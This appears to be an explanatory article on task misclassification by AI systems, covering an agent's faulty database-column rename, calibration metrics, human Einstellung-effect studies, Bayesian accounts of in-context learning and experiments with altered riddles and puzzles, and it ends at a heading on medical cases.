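# Task misclassification by AI systems: mistaking hard or ambiguous tasks for routine ones

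## What task misclassification is and how confidence is measured

Task misclassification is the error of mistaking a task for one of a different kind or difficulty. A person makes this error when they assume a contract is the standard form and sign it without reading a clause that someone changed. An AI system makes it when a request resembles work that was common in its training but needs something else, and the system handles it like that work anyway. A practiced mode is a way of responding that training has made likely for tasks that look a certain way. Practiced modes usually work well because most requests that look routine are routine. Theories differ on why a system stays in a practiced mode when a request is an exception.

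These systems run on language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI models that learn from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are small units of text such as words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its reasoning effort is the amount of this reasoning it writes, usually counted in tokens. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a database.

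### An example: renaming a database column

Suppose a company sells goods online and keeps its orders in a database. An engineer finds the column name `region` unclear and asks an agent to change it to `sales_region`. The agent, which has access to the web shop's code, treats the request as text replacement. It replaces the old name in the 41 places it finds in the code, renames the column, and runs the shop's automatic tests, which pass. A final search for the old name finds nothing, and the agent reports the job done with 98% confidence. That night the invoicing program, whose code another team keeps elsewhere, queries the database for `region`, gets an error and sends no invoices.

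Database engineers know that editing text is a small part of renaming a column. Microsoft's *Overview of Rename Refactoring* describes renaming as traditionally the easy part and updating everything that refers to the old name as the difficult part. Many outside programs typically use one database, according to TDAN, a newsletter on data administration, and whoever makes the change can't control some of them. Agile Data's *The Rename Column Database Refactoring* therefore describes a slow procedure: engineers add the new column next to the old one, install a trigger (a small program inside the database) that copies every change from one to the other, move the outside programs to the new name, and drop the old column only after a fixed date.

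The agent treated the job as text replacement and did that correctly. Search-and-replace is the right method for replacing text, and no old text remained, which is the natural thing to check. The shop's tests cover only the shop. These checks could have caught a careless replacement, but not the mistake of treating the job as text replacement in the first place.

Suppose three in ten such columns have a reader outside the shop's code. The agent's work succeeds 98% of the time if there is no outside reader and fails if there is one, so its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0, or about 69%. The agent reports 98% because it assumes there is no outside reader, treating the 0.7 as 1. Passing tests don't change the odds of an outside reader, because they are equally likely to pass whether or not there is one. The database's query log could have changed those odds, but an agent has little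 reason to check it unless it already doubts its reading of the task.

This agent misjudged the kind of task, which is different from misjudging its difficulty. Imagine another agent that knows other programs read the column and plans the slow procedure, but allows for two such programs when there are forty, and stops after the second. Its method is right but it does too little, so more reasoning effort or a longer search could fix the error. More effort would help the agent that mistook the job for text replacement much less, unless it used some of that effort to reconsider what the job was. Otherwise it would only search the wrong place more thoroughly. The two errors often occur together, since a database change that looks like a text edit also looks easy.

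Records of real agents partly fit this picture. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) separates fresh mistakes from those that follow from earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, were the most common mistakes, but only 35% of them were fresh. An agent's first mistake was most often an error of reasoning or planning, as in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Early mistakes also tended to persist. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that jump may reflect difficulty alone, because a hard stretch of work produces several mistakes in a row whether or not the first causes the rest. "Reasoning or planning" also covers far more than misreading the task, so these figures don't measure how many early mistakes were misclassifications.

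### Inability, invention and random error

An agent that cannot carry out a staged database change will fail at it even if it understands the request. A rough way to distinguish this from misclassification is to tell the agent that other programs read the column by name. If it then proceeds correctly, it already had the ability. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, gives a similar explanation for models that recommend walking to a nearby car wash. On its account, the models know that a car must be present to be washed but fail to activate that knowledge in context.

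The line is harder to draw from only the record of a failed run. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sorts agents' failures into categories that include gaps in domain knowledge, fabrication, wrong strategy and faulty implementation. The renaming error looks like a wrong strategy, but the paper's rule classes a failure as a knowledge gap whenever a domain expert would have avoided it, and a database administrator would have avoided this one. A count of "knowledge gaps" may therefore include many misread tasks. *AgentRx* (2026) has a category closer to task misclassification, for agents that misunderstand the user's intent or constraints and so pursue the wrong objective. It separates these failures from missing information and tool errors.

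Missing information should be treated separately, because a system can read a task correctly and still fail if the task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions and context do not settle what is wanted. The renaming request was not underspecified, because the engineer obviously wanted the company's programs to keep working, and the agent could have found out which ones used the column.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as fact. The agent's closing report would count under this broad definition, since the job was not done. But the agent did not make up data or results, which is the narrower sense of the term. The tests did pass, and the old name was gone from the code. A reviewer who checked these statements would find them true, which is part of why the error is hard to catch.

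*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts, and measures inconsistency as variance's share of total error. A misread task should show up mainly as bias, because a misleading request is equally misleading on every attempt. However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the formula counts practically all of its error on that question as variance, however rarely the model deviates. If an agent renames the column properly in 60 runs and by text replacement in the other 40, its errors would look almost purely erratic by this measure, even though all 40 failures are the same.

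### Plain tasks taken for tricks

The definition also covers treating a task as harder than it is. For example, an agent asked to rename a column in a scratch table that nobody else uses might add a trigger, set a transition period and notify every team. The result would be correct, but the agent would have done far more work than the task needed.

In other cases the answer itself is wrong. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the puzzle because Monday is three days after Friday. Across 30 such pairs, nine language models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, mostly because they still answered as if there were a trick. The models ran with extended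 reasoning switched off, so the result is weak evidence about how models perform when they use it.

The cowboy questions form a minimal pair, two versions of a question that differ in one small detail that changes the right answer. Testing both versions matters because a high score on trick questions alone doesn't show that a system can tell them from plain ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Says Walk* that a model can answer questions with a hidden constraint correctly just by favouring the cautious option, without reasoning about the constraint. The models they tested missed some constraints that were present and applied others that were absent.

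### Calibration and discrimination

A misread task would do less harm if the system's confidence fell along with its chances of success, because the system could then stop, ask or hand the work to a person. One can measure whether confidence falls this way, given a stated or implied probability of success for each task and a judgment of whether the attempt succeeded.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish several ways to obtain the probability. One can compute it from the model's token probabilities, ask the model to state it in words, or infer it from behaviour such as hedging and refusing. The results can differ for the same model, and a user normally sees only the stated probability and the behaviour.

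Confidence can also be measured before or after a model attempts a task. In-advance confidence is the model's estimate, before it starts, of how likely it is to succeed; after-the-fact confidence is its estimate once it has an answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for in-advance estimates on 1,140 Python coding tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. They set the reasoning models' reasoning budget to zero because these models could otherwise solve a task in their hidden reasoning before giving an estimate.

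Calibration is the match between stated probabilities of success and how often success follows. Of all the tasks to which a calibrated agent gives 70%, it completes 70%. Overconfidence is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive. Now take an agent that attempts ten tasks, gives 80% for each, and succeeds at five. Its mean prediction is 80% and its success rate 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. (Ten tasks are few, but a calibrated agent would do this badly only about 3% of the time.)

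The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Each success here costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure 0.8² = 0.64, which averages to 0.34.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups predictions of similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

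$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

All ten predictions fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.30.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn success had higher confidence than a randomly drawn failure. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In this set, the five successes and five failures make 25 pairs, all tied in confidence. A tie conventionally counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5.

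The same five successes and five failures look quite different if the agent's confidence changes:

| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% for every task | 0 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the successes, 70% for the failures | 30 points | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 70% for the successes, 90% for the failures | 30 points | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

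The agent that gives 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which tasks to trust it with. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the other measures. The agent that gives 90% and 70% has a worse ECE than the original, but its confidence separates every failure from every success. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting the 90s and 70s in one wide bin would lower this agent's ECE from 0.40 to 0.30.

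For misread tasks, AUROC seems more useful than calibration, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard it as less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Someone with a record of past results can correct inflated confidence, for example by treating an agent's 90% as near-certain success and its 70% as likely failure. No such correction helps when an agent gives 80% to every task, because its confidence doesn't distinguish one task from another. An agent is likely to do this when misread tasks look just like routine ones. If they look *more* routine than the rest, the result moves towards the bottom row, where the agent is most confident on the tasks it fails.

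A single confidence figure also mixes sources of doubt that call for different responses. An ambiguous request calls for asking a question or holding back, while missing knowledge calls for looking things up. Standard calibration metrics treat these two kinds of uncertainty alike. All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, though most ranked their chances of success better than guessing would. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that overconfidence was greatest on the hardest tests.

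## Theories of why a task is misread and why the error lasts

The idea that practice can make someone misread a task comes from experiments on people. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins gave volunteers a series of problems about water jars. In one, jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the task is to measure exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The other practice problems had the same solution, B − A − 2C. Later the volunteers got jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25. The practiced formula gives the wrong answer, 76 − 28 − 6 = 42. Filling A and pouring off enough to fill C is shorter and gives the right one, 28 − 3 = 25.

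In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe volunteers who practiced a formula on water jar problems and then met one it couldn't solve. Many said that problem had no solution, but people who had skipped the practice solved it quickly, so it was not hard in itself. Psychologists call this the Einstellung (mental set) effect: in a familiar context, the first idea that comes to mind keeps a person from considering others. Pressure makes the effect worse. When Luchins gave the problems to schoolchildren under ordinary conditions, 58% failed the one that the formula didn't fit. When the children believed that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 95 out of 98 failed it. More practice with the formula also makes people do worse, as Crooks and McNeil found in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*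 (2009).

The volunteers had good reason to try the formula first, since it had worked every time. It is harder to explain why so many didn't look for another method after it produced 42.

### How people recognise a kind of problem

People have to decide that a formula fits a problem before they can apply it, and they often decide very early. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) describes earlier research showing that college students can sometimes identify the type of an algebra problem after its first phrase. The words "a river steamer", for example, suggest a question about travelling upstream and downstream.

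Chi and her colleagues studied how people decide what kind of problem they are facing. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working them out. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy, and took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates. In a second study, the researchers wrote problems in which the objects did not indicate which law applied. One undergraduate grouped two of these problems under conservation of energy because their wording was about energy, although solving them requires conservation of momentum. This is a small example of task misclassification,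 since a student who picks the wrong law will then pick the wrong equations.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the sharp contrast between beginners and experts. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) describes an attempt in which the contrast appeared only when the researcher built it into the choice of problems. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) reviews replications in which more advanced beginners used both objects and laws to categorize problems. So beginners can see more than the surface of a problem. It is safer to conclude that surface features mislead people when they suggest one method and the problem needs another, which is uncommon in ordinary problem sets.

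A language model can do better than Chi's undergraduates when asked to sort problems. For *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), a physics teacher gave 60 of his own exam questions to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with Chi's original instruction. The model grouped them by topic and method of solution. But the instruction told it to think about what kind of problem each one was. An agent asked to rename a database column gets no such instruction and may never consider what kind of task it has.

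The psychologist James Reason gave a general explanation of these errors in *Human Error* (1990). He argued that when a situation calls for a response, memory supplies routines that resemble the one needed, and if several fit, people tend to use the one they have used most often. He called such errors "strong-but-wrong" because the action would have been right in a more common situation. Exceptions are especially risky because they usually share most of their features with the usual case. A driver who has turned left at the same junction every working day may turn left on a Saturday too.

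### Why experts don't notice

Reason's account explains why people start wrong better than it explains why they persist. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied persistence in *Why good thoughts block better ones* by tracking the eyes of expert chess players. They showed the players a position and asked them to find the shortest win for White. White could win with the smothered mate, a five-move pattern that every good player knows, or with a less familiar solution that took three moves.

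The players found the smothered mate quickly and said they were now looking for something shorter. Their eyes kept returning to its squares, and none of them found the three-move win. When the researchers changed the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked, all the players in a second group found the three-move win. To explain this, Bilalić and colleagues describe a circular process. Once a player recognises a pattern, it directs attention to whatever fits the pattern, and what the player then sees makes the pattern look right, even though the player believes the search is open-minded.

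The effect is large. In an earlier experiment with the same position, half of the International Masters found the shorter win, along with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, a slightly weaker group. All of them found it once the familiar win was removed. Comparing these results with those of weaker players who saw only the changed position, Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar idea lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. Experts who had first seen the original position also took longer to solve the changed one, needing 78 seconds against 37 for experts who had not seen the original.

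Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. They gave 17 experts and 17 club players four positions, each with a familiar-looking move that seemed to lead to checkmate but didn't. In one position the move was still good, though not the best, and 8 players in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, which all of the experts and most of the club players avoided. The position with the good move always came first, so the players may have grown more suspicious. They may also have avoided the blunders because thinking a few moves ahead exposes a blunder but reveals no problem with a decent move. Similarly, the agent that renamed a column by text replacement had no sign of a problem, because its method passed every check it made.

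In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the jar experiment on GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. Some of their problems took several additions, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. Others had a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the 7s cancel. If the long problems created a mental set, models should have done worse on the shortcut problems after seeing them. In five of six comparisons they did as well or better. This is very little evidence, because each comparison used only six problems. The long method also gives the right answer to a shortcut problem, so the test has no equivalent of the jars holding 28, 76 and 3, where the practised method fails.

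A more basic difficulty with copying the human design is that Luchins's volunteers practiced in the laboratory, while a language model gets most of its practice in training, before anyone writes a prompt. A closer equivalent is to change a detail in something that appeared often in the training data, as with the altered cowboy riddle.

### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

Resemblance and frequency, the two influences in Reason's account, are also the two ingredients of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest when one writes it in odds. For a task that may be either a routine job or an unusual variant of it,

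$$\frac{P(\text{variant}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{routine}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{variant})}{P(\text{routine})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{variant})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{routine})}$$

The first factor on the right, the prior odds, depends on how common the variant is. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often the cue appears with the variant than with the routine job.

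Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. During training, a model predicts the next words of a document better if it can infer what the document is about. On their account, the model treats a prompt the same way, using the examples as evidence to infer a hidden task and then continuing accordingly. It would therefore start out favoring tasks that were common in training.

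*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested for such an advantage. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is identical. In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did far better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, but it was still more accurate on the common tasks and wrote less reasoning for them. These models are old, and the results are ambiguous. Training on a common task makes a model better at that task and also quicker to assume it has been given that task, so a low score on a rare variant could come from less skill at the variant or from mistaking it for the common task.

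Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) more cleanly separated matching a problem to a familiar one from solving it as a new one, using small models they trained to fit lines to data. Models that had seen few distinct problems in training treated a new problem as one of those few, while models that had seen enough distinct problems solved new ones properly. The first result is close to a laboratory demonstration of task misclassification, and the second suggests that variety in training can cure it, at least for a very simple kind of task.

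### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of the requests that look like a certain routine job are really a variant that needs another method. The prior odds of the variant are then 1 to 19. If the prompt contains a cue that is four times as common in the variant as in the routine job, the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17.

If the probability that a request is not routine is 0.17, "routine" is still the better guess. A system that must choose one reading will therefore initially misread about one in six of these requests, even if it reasons perfectly.

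A system that settles on the likelier reading of a request and ignores the other will overestimate its chance of success. Suppose a request has an 83% chance of being routine and a 17% chance of being a variant, and the routine method succeeds on 95% of routine jobs and 20% of variants. The correct forecast is 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.20, or about 82%. A system that considers only the routine reading will forecast 95%, so over many such requests it will be overconfident by about 13 percentage points.

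Dropping the alternative also weakens the effect of later evidence. Suppose an error message turns up during the work that is ten times as likely if the job is the variant as if it is routine. If the system has kept both readings open, the odds of the variant rise from 4:19 to 40:19, a probability of 0.68. If it had already cut the variant's probability to 0.01, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of only 0.09.

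| | Keeps both readings: chance of variant | Forecast of success | Has cut the variant to 0.01: chance of variant | Forecast of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error message | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| After the error message | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.88 |

Both forecasts apply if the system continues with the routine method. After the same message, the first system has a strong reason to stop and reconsider, but the second still predicts success. The second would need another independent anomaly of the same strength to reach even odds. If it had set the variant's probability to exactly zero, no evidence could raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

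Bayes' rule doesn't explain why a system would cut the variant to 0.01 in the first place. One possible cause is that a language model continues a text that includes its own earlier words. Say it begins by writing that the job is a simple text replacement. In most documents, such a sentence is good evidence about what follows, because writers usually know what they are doing. If the model gives its own sentence similar weight, a likelihood ratio of about 21 to 1 in favour of routine is enough to take the variant from 0.17 to 0.01. But the sentence adds no information about the job, since the model wrote it from the same prompt.

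A Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift in any direction on average when it takes in data that it generated itself. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models against this requirement and found that they violated it. The Bayesian account of in-context learning is therefore more useful as a standard for how far a system should revise its view than as a literal description of what language models compute.

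The chess experiments suggest a different reason why the error lasts. Even a system that weighs evidence correctly will stay wrong if it collects only evidence that can't distinguish between the two readings. The web shop's tests were evidence of this kind, with a likelihood ratio of 1, so a thousand of them would leave a probability of 0.17 unchanged. A system with this problem needs to collect different evidence, whereas one that has discounted the variant too heavily may collect the right evidence and dismiss it.

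### Missing ability and random error

Misreading, missing ability and random error lead to different expectations about what happens when someone repeats a task many times or changes how they present it:

| Explanation | Wrong answers over many runs | If someone says what kind of task it is | If one takes a majority vote over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | The same one, usually the right answer to the familiar task | Mostly succeeds | Helps only if most runs read the task correctly |
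| Missing ability | May repeat or vary | Still fails | Helps little |
| Random error | Scattered | Changes little | Helps a lot |

The human studies used controls to rule out a lack of ability as the cause of the errors. People who had not practiced the formula solved the last jar problem, and the chess experts found the shorter win once the familiar one was gone. Repeated errors alone would not have ruled this out, because someone with a false belief about physics will also give the same wrong answer every time. For a language model, the equivalent control is to remove the misleading cue or give a hint, as in the renaming example. Because a hint can also supply missing knowledge, it should identify the task without explaining how to do it.

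The main evidence for random error is *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several universities and research groups. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times on reasoning models current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about AI safety. On all of them, variation between runs made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

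Part of this trend reflects difficulty, since harder questions draw longer reasoning. But the researchers also found it within single questions. When they split the runs on each science question at the median length, the longer runs had much less consistent errors than the shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. They found a similar result on software tasks when they split the runs by number of actions.

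These results count against the idea that most failures on hard tasks are misreadings. They are weaker evidence about tasks that look easier than they are. Exam questions usually state the task clearly, so a model has few chances to mistake them for something else. A model is also likely to reason only briefly about a task it misreads as routine, and the study found the most consistent errors on questions with short reasoning. Some of those errors could be misreadings, although a false belief or a mistake in the answer key would look the same.

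In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the second trend noisy. If the trend on easy questions holds more widely, better models will mostly stop making careless errors on easy tasks, and misreadings may make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

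The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, consistent error fell faster than variation, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it steadily. But the models had seen only one kind of task, so they could not have mistaken it for another.

*The Hot Mess of AI* suggests, but does not establish, that long runs vary more because small deviations build up unless something corrects them. Misreading could also contribute. If a model reconsiders its first reading of the task in some long runs and keeps it in others, its answers will differ between runs even though each follows from a definite view of the task.

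The distribution of wrong answers separates misreading from noise better than variance's share of the total error does. Suppose a model answers a four-option question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. If the 40 errors come from misreading, nearly all should fall on one wrong option. If they come from noise that favours no option, about 13 should fall on each of the three. Under the squared-error formula, one of several the study used, variance makes up 60% of the total error in the first case and 73% in the second. The share of errors on the most common wrong answer differs more, at close to 100% in the first case and about 33% in the second.

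Combining several attempts should also affect the two kinds of error differently. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size, but the consistent part of the error did not change. For a task with one right answer and one tempting wrong one, a majority vote can even reduce accuracy. A vote over many runs will nearly always be right if the model misreads the task in 40% of runs, but nearly always wrong if it misreads the task in 60%, and the broad agreement between runs will then make the wrong answer look well supported.

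Noise can also make wrong answers cluster to some extent, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The misreading theory makes a stronger prediction: a person who knows the familiar version of a task can name the wrong answer in advance. For jars of 28, 76 and 3, the expected wrong answer is the formula that yields 42. For the altered cowboy riddle, it is that the day of the week is a horse. Different models should also tend to give the same wrong answer if they learned the familiar version from similar text. *The Hot Mess of AI* cites earlier work in which the errors of larger models became more alike, but shared gaps in knowledge would also produce that pattern. A model that misreads a task should give the right answer to a different question, which neither a gap in knowledge nor random error gives any particular reason to expect.

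## Experiments with altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers can test whether a model reads a task or just recognises it by changing one detail of a problem that is common in training data, so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. The altered version is often easier than the original. If a model solves the original but fails the easier version, the failure is probably not due to a lack of ability.

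### Riddles with the trick removed

The cowboy riddle is one of the 30 pairs that Fascendini and colleagues built this way. In their wording, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, while in the altered version he leaves on Monday. In another pair, three girls share one umbrella on the way to school and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas.

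The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, collecting 5,400 responses. They instructed the models to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct answers | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct answers | 50.5% | 80.5% |
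| Models: answers that relied on a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: answers that relied on a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, models had looked for a trick. The marking was lenient, and an answer counted as wrong only if it contradicted the question or failed to solve it. For the altered cowboy riddle, the horse counted as a correct answer, because a horse called Sunday is consistent with leaving on Monday. Saying that the three girls stayed dry because it wasn't raining would be wrong, since the altered question says that it was.

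Few of the human participants knew the original riddles, and the researchers dropped the eight answers where someone did. A person who has never encountered the original can't confuse the altered version with it, so these participants resemble the people in Luchins's experiments who skipped the practice problems. Their score of 80.5% shows that people who don't know the originals can easily read the altered riddles correctly, but people who had heard the originals hundreds of times might do much worse.

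The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on genuine riddles to 34.6% on altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped least, from 96.0% to 86.0%. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 57.4% on the altered riddles. The researchers report that extended reasoning was off for every model, but they describe explicitly disabling it only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on default settings. If Gemini's defaults allowed some hidden reasoning, that could explain part of its lead.

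To test whether memorization caused the errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. They chose 40% because a shorter opening may not identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves little to recall except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored how closely each continuation matched the real text.

Models were more accurate on riddles they had memorized more closely, but less accurate on altered versions of those riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in the memorization measure multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. If a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, its accuracy would rise to 59% on the original and fall to 43% on the altered version. This is the study's best evidence of misreading, because a general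 difference in reasoning ability should move both scores in the same direction.

However, memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead a model to misread an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, the highest rate of any model, yet Gemini read most of the altered versions correctly.

### Mathematics and logic puzzles

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that extended reasoning mostly made the problem worse in models from 2024 and 2025, even though writing out its thinking gives a model more chances to notice the word "Monday". They call the tendency to override a stated condition in favour of a familiar solution "reasoning rigidity".

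Their test has 164 questions. For the mathematical half, they had a language model write five altered versions of each of 220 competition problems (90 from the AIME, a demanding American contest for school students, and 130 from a standard test set called MATH500). A second model and then a person with mathematical training removed versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, which left 84 of the 1,100. The other 80 questions are simplified versions of ten classic puzzles. In one, the task is to measure exactly 3 gallons with jugs that hold 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons, and the answer is to fill the first jug. Another alters the rabbit-breeding puzzle that produces the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, by making the rabbits permanently infertile.

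Four of the models can run with extended reasoning on or off, which gives the cleanest comparison:

| Model | Altered AIME, reasoning off | Altered AIME, reasoning on | Altered puzzles, reasoning off | Altered puzzles, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 30% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% | 21% | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 46% | 66% | 66% |

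On the puzzles, three of the four models scored at least 20 points lower with reasoning on than with it off. The smaller differences on the altered AIME problems could be due to chance, because only 34 of those problems remained after filtering and the margins of error are about 7 points. The gap between original and altered problems is much larger. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on solved 73% of the original AIME problems and 30% of the altered ones.

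Jang and colleagues also tried to distinguish runs where the model missed the changed condition from runs where it noticed the condition but overrode it. They had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each run and judge whether the reasoning had taken in the conditions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B passed this check in 96% of its puzzle runs, but only 38% of those runs ended in the right answer. The check is crude because it tests only whether part of the reasoning resembles a step of the correct solution. Still, the result suggests that many of these runs began with a correct reading and later lost it. This differs from misreading the task at the start, and a model that stuck to its first reading would avoid it.

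To track drift toward the original problem, the researchers compared each paragraph of reasoning with worked solutions to the original and altered problems and recorded which it resembled more. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs resembled the original solution, then fell sharply. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. Part of the link between this share and accuracy is true almost by definition, because a model already solving the original problem will write paragraphs that resemble the original solution.

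The errors took three forms:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model keeps proposing new readings of a condition that is already clear. In the rabbit puzzle, one model dismissed "permanently infertile" as too trivial, decided that it meant temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the question contains a typing error or a bad translation. One puzzle stated outright that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model called that statement a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
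- **Partial instruction attention:** the model acts on only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

The mathematical half of the test has a serious weakness. The paper prints six sample problems, and three of them are faulty. One asks for every *x* that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2$$

and lists 3 and −1 as the answers, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the minimum of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third asks for the smallest value of *a* + *b*, where *b* can be any number greater than 1, so no smallest value exists. A careful model would lose marks on problems like these, and extended reasoning may make careful answers more common. The puzzles are better evidence because anyone can check the answers.

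As a remedy, Jang and colleagues propose an algorithm that restates the problem, but they report no results for it. When they limited Qwen3-32B to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but on the originals it fell from 73% to 29%. Choosing the right limit therefore requires knowing whether a problem is familiar or altered, which is what the model gets wrong. But more reasoning helped OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH500 problems, where its accuracy rose from 27% at its lowest reasoning effort to 39% at its highest.

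Haq and colleagues' small set of sums showed little sign that earlier examples trap a model. However, models took three steps to solve sums that a shortcut solves in one, which the researchers interpreted as a mental set. But the researchers had asked the models for step-by-step reasoning in those runs. Without that request, the models took one step whenever they got the sum right, so the extra steps probably reflect the instruction.

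### Medical cases

Unlike most tasks, riddles and contest problems have a famous original. In medicine, a model may instead mistake a patient for a typical case and give the usual diagnosis, even though the patient's symptoms differ in one important way.

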